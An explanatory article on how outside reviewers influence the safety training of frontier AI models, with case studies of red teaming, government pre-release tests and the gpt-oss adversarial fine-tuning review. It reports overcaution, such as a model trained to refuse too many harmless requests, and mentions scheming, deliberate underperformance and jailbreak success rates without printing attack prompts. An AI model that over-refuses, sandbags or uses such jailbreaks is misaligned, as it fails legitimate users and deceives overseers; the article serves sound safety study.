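# How outside reviewers shape the safety training of frontier AI models before release

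## How a frontier model is trained, tested and released, and who reviews it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The best-known examples are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Before releasing one, a developer usually has people outside the company test the model, advise on how it should behave, or check the developer's evidence that it is safe. These external reviewers may work for a government institute, a research non-profit, a child-protection charity or a hospital, or may simply be skilled at breaking software. They report their findings to the developer, whose staff decide whether to change the model's training, the filters around it, the settings of the product, or nothing.

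Which of those changes is practical depends largely on how far the model has got when the reviewer sees it.

### From raw text to a finished product

Training begins with pretraining. A developer gathers a very large body of text, usually with code and images, and has a neural network predict each fragment from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right fragments slightly more likely. The pretraining data for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

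Outsiders seldom take part in this stage, except by supplying tools that help clean the data. OpenAI states in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it screens training data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), hateful content and violence. It adds that most of the effective testing and mitigation comes after pretraining, because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context. Removing a table of lethal drug doses because it is dangerous to someone considering suicide, for instance, would also make the model less useful to a nurse.

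A freshly pretrained model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave well. OpenAI (2025) reported that the methods it used for GPT-4.5 included two established ones, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

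In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs many prompts with answers it would like to see and trains the model to produce similar answers. Some prompts are dangerous requests, paired with a refusal, and others might be messages from someone in distress, paired with a careful reply. A clinician or child-protection specialist can write these examples, correct them, or tell the developer what they should contain.

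In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Anthropic recruits crowd workers through data-work platforms to do this. The developer uses a large number of these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people would prefer one to the other, with no gap meaning an even chance and a wide gap meaning near certainty. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can score far more answers than people could, but it also reproduces the human judges' mistakes. If the judges liked confident answers about medication and did not notice that some were wrong, the main model will learn to give more confident wrong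 answers. A pharmacist who spots this pattern has found a fault in the reward model's scoring as well as in the main model's answers.

Recent models go through more reinforcement learning. OpenAI uses it to train its o-series models on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company reports that these models can reason about its safety policies when a request looks unsafe.

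Throughout the process the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. Each is a complete working model, so outsiders can test one while training continues. The developer may also make a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request, however harmful. This helps testers because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. If a model refuses to give a tester a nerve-agent recipe, the tester can't tell whether it could have supplied one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving a helpful-only model to a panel of subject-matter experts as part of its assessments of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts devised biological scenarios, worked through them from beginning to end, and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

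Towards the end of training, the developer chooses a release candidate, the version it plans to launch unless testing reveals a reason not to. By then it is also building a product around the model, including classifiers, which are separate models trained to flag or block harmful prompts or answers. Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, has a two-stage system for hacking requests. A detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then examines that traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges reworked to resemble the attacks that worried it most, then added attacks from its own automated red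 teamers. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures.

The system prompt is simpler. It is a set of standing instructions in plain language that the developer or a business customer places before the user's conversation. Rewriting it doesn't change the model's weights, but it can still affect the model's behavior. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai app improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, both in single questions and in longer conversations.

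Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. They differ in their safeguards, meaning everything that limits harmful use, from the model's own training to account bans. Anyone can use Fable, while Anthropic reserves Mythos for organisations and individuals it has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same arrangement for their successors in November. A reviewer's verdict on "the model" may therefore apply to one product but not to another built on the same weights.

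Developers publish a system card when they launch a model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre that compared several system cards, defines them as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. For most readers, the card is the main record of what outsiders did. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and that it engages external evaluators to test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. It says their input contributes to its risk ratings and the decision to launch, but does not list training among the things their input contributes to.

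### Why the timing of a test matters

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives two examples of how the company's staff can respond to a harmful output: they can update the reward models during training, or adjust the system prompt of a model already in use. While training continues, the developer can turn a finding into new example answers or a correction to the scoring, and the remaining training will adjust the weights accordingly. Once there is a release candidate, changing the weights means training the model further. Training against one fault can also change other behaviour. A model that learns to refuse more questions about explosives may start refusing chemistry homework, so the developer has to repeat tests that the candidate had already passed. The developer can do this if it is willing to delay the launch, but it is easier to change something around the model,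 such as its system prompt.

Anthropic took that course with its tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Evaluations shortly before launch indicated that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so Anthropic added new detection methods and an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. An outside group, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, prompted a similar change during the 2024 US election. The institute, which studies extremism and disinformation, worked with Anthropic to learn when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that pointed users with election questions to sources such as TurboVote, without changing the model's knowledge.

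Earlier access leaves more time to fix the faults that reviewers find. From early March to late June 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 external red teamers a series of GPT-4o snapshots at different stages of training and safety work. They tested in four phases, the first three through an internal tool and the last through the full iPhone app. In the early phases they could find faults while there was still time to train them out, and in the last they could find faults that only appear in the finished product. In its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its later o3 model also received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

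Reviewing a model early or late in the process has drawbacks. A fault found in a March checkpoint may be gone by June, and new ones may have appeared. A launch candidate is much closer to what the public will use, but reviewers have little time to test it. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release. It ran three sets of tasks related to AI research, but relied more heavily on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers. A company can use that conclusion to help decide whether to launch, but it offers little that could be used in training.

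A finding that comes too late to change one model may still be used for the next. OpenAI ran regression tests on GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, by retrying the jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) found in earlier testing periods. It also drew some of Astra's safety tests from requests that human red teamers had written. The wait for the next model can be short, as when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1.

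### Who the reviewers are

The government institutes with the longest record are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their strength is national security, especially weapons and hacking, where officials may know things that company employees are not allowed to know. CAISI reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, that developers frequently gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that its agreements allowed for testing in classified settings. UK AISI was among the outside testers of Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Such access depends on the developer's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test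 Mythos 5.1.

Research evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research use their own methods and are most useful on questions that have no standard test. METR studies how much work a model can do without help. Apollo looks for scheming, which in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes a model's attempts to subvert the mechanisms meant to control it or its successors. OpenAI has given several organisations direct access to a model's chain of thought for this kind of work, because deliberate underperformance on a test may be visible only there.

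Child-protection groups know what grooming and abuse look like, and the law bars most other people from handling abuse material. Thorn is an American non-profit that builds detection tools. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds abuse images online, works to have them removed, and keeps lists of hashes, digital fingerprints that let a computer recognise a known image. These groups often provide a tool or a set of rules rather than testing the model. OpenAI runs Thorn's classifier on every image that users upload or generate, to catch abuse images nobody has catalogued, and in 2024 it committed to Thorn's design principles for child safety.

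Clinicians and crisis services can judge whether an answer would help the person who asked. A flat refusal, for example, can be a bad answer to someone in despair. Anthropic consults ThroughLine, a company that specialises in online crisis support, about how Claude should respond on self-harm and mental health. Anthropic passes the advice to the team that trains the model, so that Claude does not simply refuse to engage or misread what a user intends. OpenAI has a Global Physician Network that advises on similar questions.

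The individual red teamers who tested GPT-4o came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. This breadth matters because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. OpenAI distinguishes their work from that of the experts who tried the biological scenarios. Red teamers stress-test particular safeguards, while those experts judged how useful the model would be for a real task, though in practice one person may do both.

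### A short timeline

OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. The American and British governments founded their AI safety institutes later that year. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements to give the American institute access to new models before and after release, and that November the two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, when the British one became the AI Security Institute in February and the American one became CAISI in June. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says the American institute's core work stayed much the same. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed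 agreements with CAISI in May 2026. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements with embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on what each evaluation needs, those four may see model checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

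## What counts as influence on training

A reviewer has influenced training if the model, or a trained safeguard such as a classifier, differs from what it would have been without the review. Working inside the company or writing a long report does not count unless it leads the developer to train something differently.

A reviewer influences training if the developer would have built a different model without the review. This is hard to prove because nobody can inspect the model that would have been built, but without the comparison reviewers would get credit for every improvement that happened to follow their review. The influence can also be harmful, as when a reviewer's complaint leads to a model that refuses harmless questions. It may appear only in a later model if the developer saves the finding for its next round of training.

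### Six things that can follow a review

| What happens after the review | Is it influence on training? |
|---|---|
| The developer changes the model's weights, for example by adding new example answers or correcting the reward model | Yes |
| The developer changes a written rule about how the model should behave | Only once it trains a model or classifier on the new rule |
| The developer retrains a classifier | Yes, even if the main model stays the same |
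| The developer changes a product setting, such as a system prompt or a banner | No |
| The developer delays, restricts or cancels the release | No, unless it uses the time for more training |
| The reviewer reports, and nobody documents an effect | Unknown |

Developers use written rules to compose and grade example answers, so a new rule on eating disorders would change the model's weights the next time a company trained on it. If the company gave the rule only to the staff who investigate reported accounts, the model would not change. Similarly, retraining a classifier on a reviewer's attacks counts as influence on training, but lowering the score at which it blocks a message does not, because that only changes a setting.

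A change marked "no" in the table can still be important. The election banner that Anthropic added after working with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could help users right away, without retraining. Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 concerned a launch decision, which can matter more than any single correction to the weights.

The last row covers both reviews that had no effect and reviews whose effect stayed secret. In its reply to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said that some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, citing some of the government testing by CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI may have retrained a model because of an unpublished finding, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

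### Four activities called external testing

Some kinds of review are much more likely than others to produce something a developer can train on. In November 2025, OpenAI described three types of outside assessment and treated red teaming as a separate activity.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods to reach its own conclusion about a capability. Evaluations of GPT-5 covered areas including long unsupervised tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and hacking. The result is usually a score or a judgement. The company can learn from a high score on virology questions that the model may be dangerous, but not which of its answers to train differently.

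In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's own tests and the conclusions it draws from them, and may not need to use the model. In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their own work and fill in a structured survey, as the panel for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 did. Their comments can identify specific bad answers, though OpenAI used that panel's scores in its deployment assessment.

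When red teamers succeed, they have a prompt that worked. Of the four, this is the closest to ready-made training data, because the developer can pair the prompt with a refusal and train on both. However, OpenAI describes red-teaming data as material for developing evaluations, so a successful attack may be used in a test that the next model has to pass, not as a training example.

One organisation can do several of these jobs on the same model. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reviewed OpenAI's methods for its gpt-oss release, ran its own evaluations and did manual red teaming.

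### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download the weights and train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the problem, points out that earlier evaluations had studied open models only in their released form.

OpenAI therefore trained the model as an attacker might. According to its model card, OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward a copy of gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one version on web browsing and expert biology data, and another on hacking exercises, to see whether either could reach "High" capability. At that level, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, calls for stronger safeguards.

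Few outsiders have the computing power to repeat such work, so OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise the method. They received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had an hour to question the paper's authors. Together they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as high urgency.

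METR (2025), which had submitted 17 of the recommendations, wrote that OpenAI reported adopting nine of them. METR's table adds up to eight, including five of its six high-urgency items. The difference may come from the sixth high-urgency item, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI listed it as implemented, but METR called it partially addressed because OpenAI said it had internal thresholds without sharing them.

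Several of the adopted recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. METR thought it especially important because OpenAI's o3, a model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests but not on this one. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also added a test built from 52 unpublished procedures, which the model could not have seen in training. To give the attacker's version more practice, OpenAI trained it on procedures into which o3 had inserted errors.

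The model card also gives reasons for refusing three high-urgency recommendations:

- One reviewer proposal was to apply best-of-N scaffolding, which generates several attempts and picks the best, to every evaluation. OpenAI had tried it on some and expected little from full reruns.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same safety signal.
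- The third was to measure how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that its closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in questions used in these tests, so the comparison would reveal little.

The review was productive, and it changed the weights of the attacker's version, which OpenAI built for the experiment. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports that the review changed the gpt-oss model people could download. The instructions to reviewers made such a change unlikely. Recommendations had to concern additional evaluations or ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. An earlier version of the instructions had also invited ideas for mitigations. METR offered one, at low priority, and its table shows that OpenAI did not adopt it.

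The review improved the evidence for a release decision. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the attacker's versions stayed below the High threshold, and the company released the model.

### The American and British tests of 2024

The joint government tests in late 2024 looked more likely to affect training, at least for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the testers attacked its safeguards. US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI had access to an upgraded version before Anthropic launched it on 22 October. They shared the findings with Anthropic before the launch, according to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

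In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI describe an attack prompt that UK AISI had developed against the previous Sonnet. Without any changes, the prompt got the new model to comply with 77.8% of harmful questions from a public set called HarmBench, and with 97.8% when allowed five attempts per question. When the model was acting as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task, a simple template raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

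A developer could train on results like these. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published with the model, mentions the joint test twice but describes no change made because of it. The institutes' summary, published four weeks after the launch, describes none either. The test produced a report with no known effect, though Anthropic may have used the attacks later, or judged that the risks at that level of capability did not justify a delay.

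The o1 test gave OpenAI less that it could use in safety training. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers hacking, biology and software development, but not safeguards. o1 solved 45% of US AISI's 40 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models, and it solved three cryptography problems that none of the others had. These results are useful for deciding how closely to guard a model, but they don't identify any answer that o1 should have refused to give.

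The institutes again shared their findings before launch. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) covers the exercise in one sentence, reporting that the institutes tested "a version" of the model and that the card does not include the results. It mentions no change to training.

### When both sides find the same fault

The o1 test turned up one kind of fault that OpenAI would have wanted to fix. The early version often made mistakes when calling software tools and formatting its output (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The testers worked around this by adjusting their prompts and adding simple ways for the model to recover from errors.

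Suppose the released o1 handled tools better than the version the institutes tested. Their report might have prompted the improvement, but OpenAI's engineers use tools with their own models every day and almost certainly noticed the problem themselves. Further training might also have fixed it before anyone reported it. If OpenAI would have made the same correction at the same time without the review, then the review had no influence on training, even if it was accurate.

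A second report of a fault can still change the resulting model. It may lead a manager to fix the fault before launch instead of afterwards, or supply examples in a language the company's staff had not tried. In either case, the reviewer deserves part of the credit. Dated records of who reported the fault and what the developer had already planned would help settle such cases.

The Claude addendum raises the same difficulty. Anthropic reports that it built test sets of prompt-injection attacks, which feed the model instructions meant to override its intended behaviour, and that it trained the new Sonnet on adversarial conversations. It describes the test sets as its own and does not link the training to the institutes' attacks on the model, though a reader who knew only about the attacks and the training might connect the two.

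### A scale of evidence

Since nobody can examine the model that would have existed without the review, claims of influence depend on indirect evidence. It comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. The developer says that a reviewer's work changed the training.
2. The reviewer confirms it.
3. Somebody publishes a measurement of the fault before and after the change.
4. An outsider tests the fix again and publishes the result.

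A developer's statement is useful evidence because its staff know what they trained and why. Anthropic has said, for instance, that it used feedback from Thorn to update classifiers and fine-tune models. But the company also benefits from appearing to listen, and such a statement doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed.

A reviewer's confirmation can correct the developer's account. For gpt-oss, OpenAI wrote that it had added plots for both biology and cybersecurity tests showing how performance rose with more attempts, but METR found such plots for only one evaluation. METR's confirmation was not fully independent, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, on the grounds that drafts are confidential. METR says the edit did not alter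 its conclusions, but comparing drafts is one of the few ways an outsider can see what a review changed.

A drop in an attack's success rate from one model version to the next does not by itself show that safety training improved. UK AISI's attack prompt succeeded on 98.7% of the HarmBench questions with the old Sonnet and 77.8% with the new one, but US AISI and UK AISI caution against attributing the drop to better safety training. UK AISI had tuned the prompt to the old model, and attacks often work less well on models they were not designed for. The success rate of another public attack rose from 25.0% to 35.7%. Much else had also changed between the two versions. In Anthropic's own tests, the new Sonnet correctly refused 89.2% of toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for the old one. Its wrong refusals of harmless prompts fell from 11.0% to 5.3% on one set of questions but rose from 1.7% to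 4.3% on another.

A better test of a fix would compare checkpoints from immediately before and after the extra training, using the same questions and grading. An outside retest should also include attacks that the developer has not seen, because a model can learn to refuse one exact prompt and still comply when someone rewords it.

The two stronger grades show whether a fault has shrunk, but not who was responsible. An outsider might prove that a jailbreak no longer works without learning whether the developer fixed it because of a review, its own tests or a customer complaint. A convincing case for influence therefore needs both a measured improvement and an account from the developer or reviewer of what led to it. In the gpt-oss review, the developer and the reviewer both confirmed changes, but these were changes to a test. In their published accounts of the 2024 government tests, neither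 the institutes nor the companies claim that training changed.

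## How a finding becomes a change in the model itself

When a tester reports a fault, the developer has to decide what the model should have done, then produce examples or scoring rules to adjust its weights toward that behavior. After the extra training, staff test the model again, ideally on prompts it has never seen. The training can fail to fix the fault or can introduce a new one.

### What the tester hands over

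*OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI handles the early steps. Red teamers usually record the prompt and the model's answer, or the whole conversation, in a set format. They add the type of harm, a risk rating and notes on how they arrived at the rating. The notes matter because a layperson may not see the danger in an answer. For example, a fraud investigator might give a polite, ordinary-looking letter a high risk rating because it uses the phrases that persuade people to call back.

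OpenAI's staff then check whether a written policy covers the answer and, if so, whether the answer breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change what they want the model to do. The tester doesn't make this decision, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and companies may disagree about what is acceptable.

Red teamers testing GPT-4o's voice mode found that the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A rule about refusing harmful requests couldn't address this, because nobody had made a harmful request. OpenAI had to decide what the model should do instead, and chose to have it always use its preset voice, which gave staff a specific behavior to train towards.

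Developers have to choose how to fix a problem that reviewers find. OpenAI lists refined instructions, retraining and product-level safeguards among the measures that often follow red teaming. Timing affects the choice, because a finding that arrives just before launch may lead only to a filter. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that a newer version of the model can make an early finding obsolete.

Developers can also prefer filters for other reasons. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon describes an outside study of nearly 800 participants by Nemesys Insights. The study put the model below Amazon's overall threshold for weapons risk, but found that the model improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for a radiological attack. Amazon responded by extending its safety filters and its monitoring of radiological topics.

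### Writing the examples

If the staff decide to retrain, they need far more prompts than the tester supplied, or the model may learn to refuse only those exact wordings. Developers therefore have a language model write variants of the tester's prompts, changing the wording, language, intended victim or excuse.

OpenAI used seeds in this way for the image generator DALL-E 3. Red teaming had exposed weaknesses involving misleading pictures, self-harm imagery and jailbreaks that produced sexual content. GPT-4 generated new requests from the red teamers' prompts, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it enough to satisfy the policy. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as an automated test, but a developer can use the same method to produce training prompts.

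The training set also needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, or the model may learn to refuse anything on the subject. *StepSafe* (2026), a study of safety training data for AI agents, pairs each of 512 red-teamed violations with a harmless twin. The red teaming also supplied faults that agents had rarely committed in recorded runs, such as faulty reporting, whose share of violations rose almost eightfold.

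Each prompt then needs a good answer. Specialists can write answers by hand, but a developer with thousands of prompts may have models draft them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did this for Beam, an open-weight model. Reflection put its safety policy into a model's system prompt and had the model write several answers to each request, along with its reasoning. A second model discarded any answer that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model rewrote the reasoning in the remaining answers so that it no longer recited the policy. Reflection then removed the policy from the prompts before training, so the model being trained had to apply the principles without seeing the text.

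With this method, if an outside specialist persuades the company to change one sentence of the written policy, rerunning the process could change the model's answers to every request that sentence covers.

Reflection worked in rounds. In each round, it trained a model, searched for prompts that made the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those prompts to the next round's training data.

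### How a ranking moves the reward model

An expert who cannot write a perfect answer may still be able to say which of two answers is better. Developers use such choices to train the reward model, which commonly predicts them with this formula:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the reward model's scores for answers a and b, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points gives it about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

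When a person prefers answer a, the training software calculates a loss, which measures how badly the reward model predicted the choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(a) − r(b))

The loss is close to zero if the reward model already scored the person's choice much higher than the other answer, and large if it scored the other answer much higher.

Suppose a user writes that her bank's security team has phoned and told her to move her savings to a "safe account". One answer explains how to make the transfer, and the other tells her to hang up and call the number on her bank card. The reward model has learned to favour direct help, so it scores the transfer instructions 1.0 and the warning 0.2, but a fraud investigator ranks the warning first.

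Training raises the warning's score and lowers the other score by the same amount. That amount is the learning rate, which the developer sets, multiplied by the difference between 1 and the probability the reward model had given the investigator's choice. This invented example uses a learning rate of 0.5, much larger than a real one, to make the effect visible.

| | Score of the warning | Score of the transfer instructions | Predicted chance that the warning wins | Loss |
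|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 1.00 | 31% | 1.17 |
| After one step | 0.54 | 0.66 | 47% | 0.75 |
| After two steps | 0.81 | 0.39 | 60% | 0.51 |

The first step changes the scores the most because the investigator's choice was most surprising at that point. In practice, the software adjusts the reward model's weights rather than the two scores directly. One ranking therefore changes this pair's scores only slightly, but it also changes the scores of similar answers, such as replies to a caller posing as the tax office.

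Other people's rankings can outweigh the investigator's. If ten people judge the same pair of answers and only the investigator prefers the warning to the transfer instructions, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives the warning a 10% chance of being preferred, which puts its score about 2.2 points below that of the instructions. The developer would have to count the investigator's vote nine times to give the two answers equal scores. It could also send such questions only to specialists, or grade the answers by a written rule.

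In a 2025 post, Anthropic says its staff can respond to flagged outputs by updating reward models, which is one way a finding can change the model itself. Anthropic also says that outside experts on terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health try challenging prompts on its models, and that their findings directly shape its policies, training and detection systems. It doesn't name a case in which an expert's report led to a new reward model.

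### Scoring by a written rule

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early use of written rules as part of the reward. After training on human preferences, GPT-4 still gave some harmful answers and refused some innocent requests. OpenAI says these faults can arise when the people comparing answers have incomplete instructions.

OpenAI added rule-based reward models, which were GPT-4 classifiers that followed a human-written rubric. The classifier read the main model's answer, usually with the prompt, and sorted it into a category. The categories in OpenAI's example are a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a bad style (such as an evasive or rambling one), disallowed content, and a safe answer that isn't a refusal. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing harmful prompts and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

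A rubric lets one specialist's judgement affect thousands of scores without being outvoted by a crowd, but a mistake in the rubric affects just as many.

Reflection scored Beam in a similar way in 2026. Its judge model passed Beam for refusing a harmful request or steering the user towards something safe. If the request was harmless, Beam passed only by answering it. When a jailbreak disguised a request, for example by encoding it, Reflection also gave the judge model the intent behind it. Reflection dropped tasks that Beam already handled reliably, so that training concentrated on the ones it still got wrong.

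### Refusing too much

Reflection AI trained Beam with a scoring rule that penalised wrong refusals, but it used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, and the model became too cautious. During reinforcement learning, Beam's rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The company saw the same trade-off in earlier versions.

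These changes happened in a "teacher", a separate copy that Reflection trained for safety and alignment. To make the final model, the company then combined this teacher's behaviour with that of a second teacher, trained for coding and other skills. This reversed much of the trade-off, with harmless answers rising by 9.9% and refusals of harmful requests falling by 4.4%, again in relative terms.

The finished Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests in Reflection's test and answered 81.5% of the harmless ones. It did worst on borderline harmless requests, answering only 70.8%. On a sample of 100,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, it refused 2.3% and redirected another 1.1%, about the same as other open-weight models. The excess caution was therefore concentrated near the subjects of the safety training. It would be hard to see in an average over all users, but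 a nurse or a fraud investigator would encounter it often.

Better safety training can reduce both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares an early version of the model with the released one on requests to identify a speaker from a recording. The model should refuse to name a private person from their voice but should recognise a famous quotation. Accuracy rose from 83% to 98% on requests it should refuse, and from 70% to 83% on those it should answer.

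Newer models can also distinguish harmful requests from permitted ones more reliably. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful hacking requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of permitted security work, up from 88.7%. Much besides safety training changed between those two models. Reflection ran a more controlled comparison, training two teacher models, with 100 billion and 501 billion parameters, on the same data by the same method. The larger one made about half as many wrong refusals but did slightly worse on harmful requests.

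### Testing the repair

The figures in the following example are invented. A tester tries 200 prompts from people who want to defraud the elderly, and the model helps with 12 of them, a failure rate of 6%. The developer trains the model on all 200 prompts, with a good answer for each, and tests it again:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The original 200 fraud prompts | 12 failures (6%) | 1 failure (0.5%) |
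| 200 newly worded fraud prompts | Not tested | 8 failures (4%) |
| Harmless questions on related subjects | 2% wrongly refused | 5% wrongly refused |

The fall from 12 failures to 1 shows that the model learned the examples it was trained on. But the drop doesn't reliably predict how the model would respond to a fraudster, who is unlikely to use the tester's exact words. The remaining failure is worth checking because the model failed on that prompt even after training on it. The example answer may be bad.

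The eight failures on new wordings are more informative, because chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 1 failure and 8. The developer has probably made a narrow patch that works best on the prompts it covers. It would have little basis for announcing that the failure rate fell from 6% to 4%. With only 200 prompts in each test, luck could easily account for a difference that small, and the new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones.

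To check whether training helped beyond the original prompts, the developer should run both the old checkpoint and the retrained model on new prompts. If the old model fails 20 of them and the retrained model fails eight, training more than halved the failures. If both fail eight, there is no sign that training helped beyond the original prompts.

The wrong refusals affect people such as a man who asks how scammers win his mother's trust, or a bank trainer who needs a sample scam call for a class. A rise of three percentage points can affect many of them because harmless questions usually outnumber harmful ones. Suppose the model receives 10,000 questions about scams and 100 come from fraudsters. If the measured rates are accurate, the retrained model would help two fewer fraudsters and turn away 297 more honest people. The developer might accept that if those two fraudsters could have emptied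 someone's savings. It could also add harmless questions that resemble the harmful ones to the training set and retrain the model.

### How training uses up a test

If the developer trains on the eight new failures, it will need another set of fresh prompts to test the result, because a prompt in the training data can no longer test how the model handles unseen cases. Staff should therefore set some prompts aside before training starts.

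When a model has written hundreds of variants from the same seed, setting some aside at random for testing leaves close copies of them in the training set. It is safer to hold back a whole style of attack, or everything from one attacker. In each fixed jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also tested Astra in longer conversations against attackers quite different from those used in training.

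Even a held-out test can make a new model look better than it is. The fixed prompts came from attackers instructed to break OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI notes that those models were therefore expected to score lower, so the comparison may exaggerate Astra's lead. The developer can keep using old prompts to check that a known fault has not come back, but passing them doesn't show that the model can withstand a new attack.

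In a safety update, OpenAI (2024) reported building tests from weaknesses in early GPT-4o checkpoints and using those tests to study later checkpoints. Such a test works only if the developer has not trained the later checkpoint on the same prompts or close copies of them.

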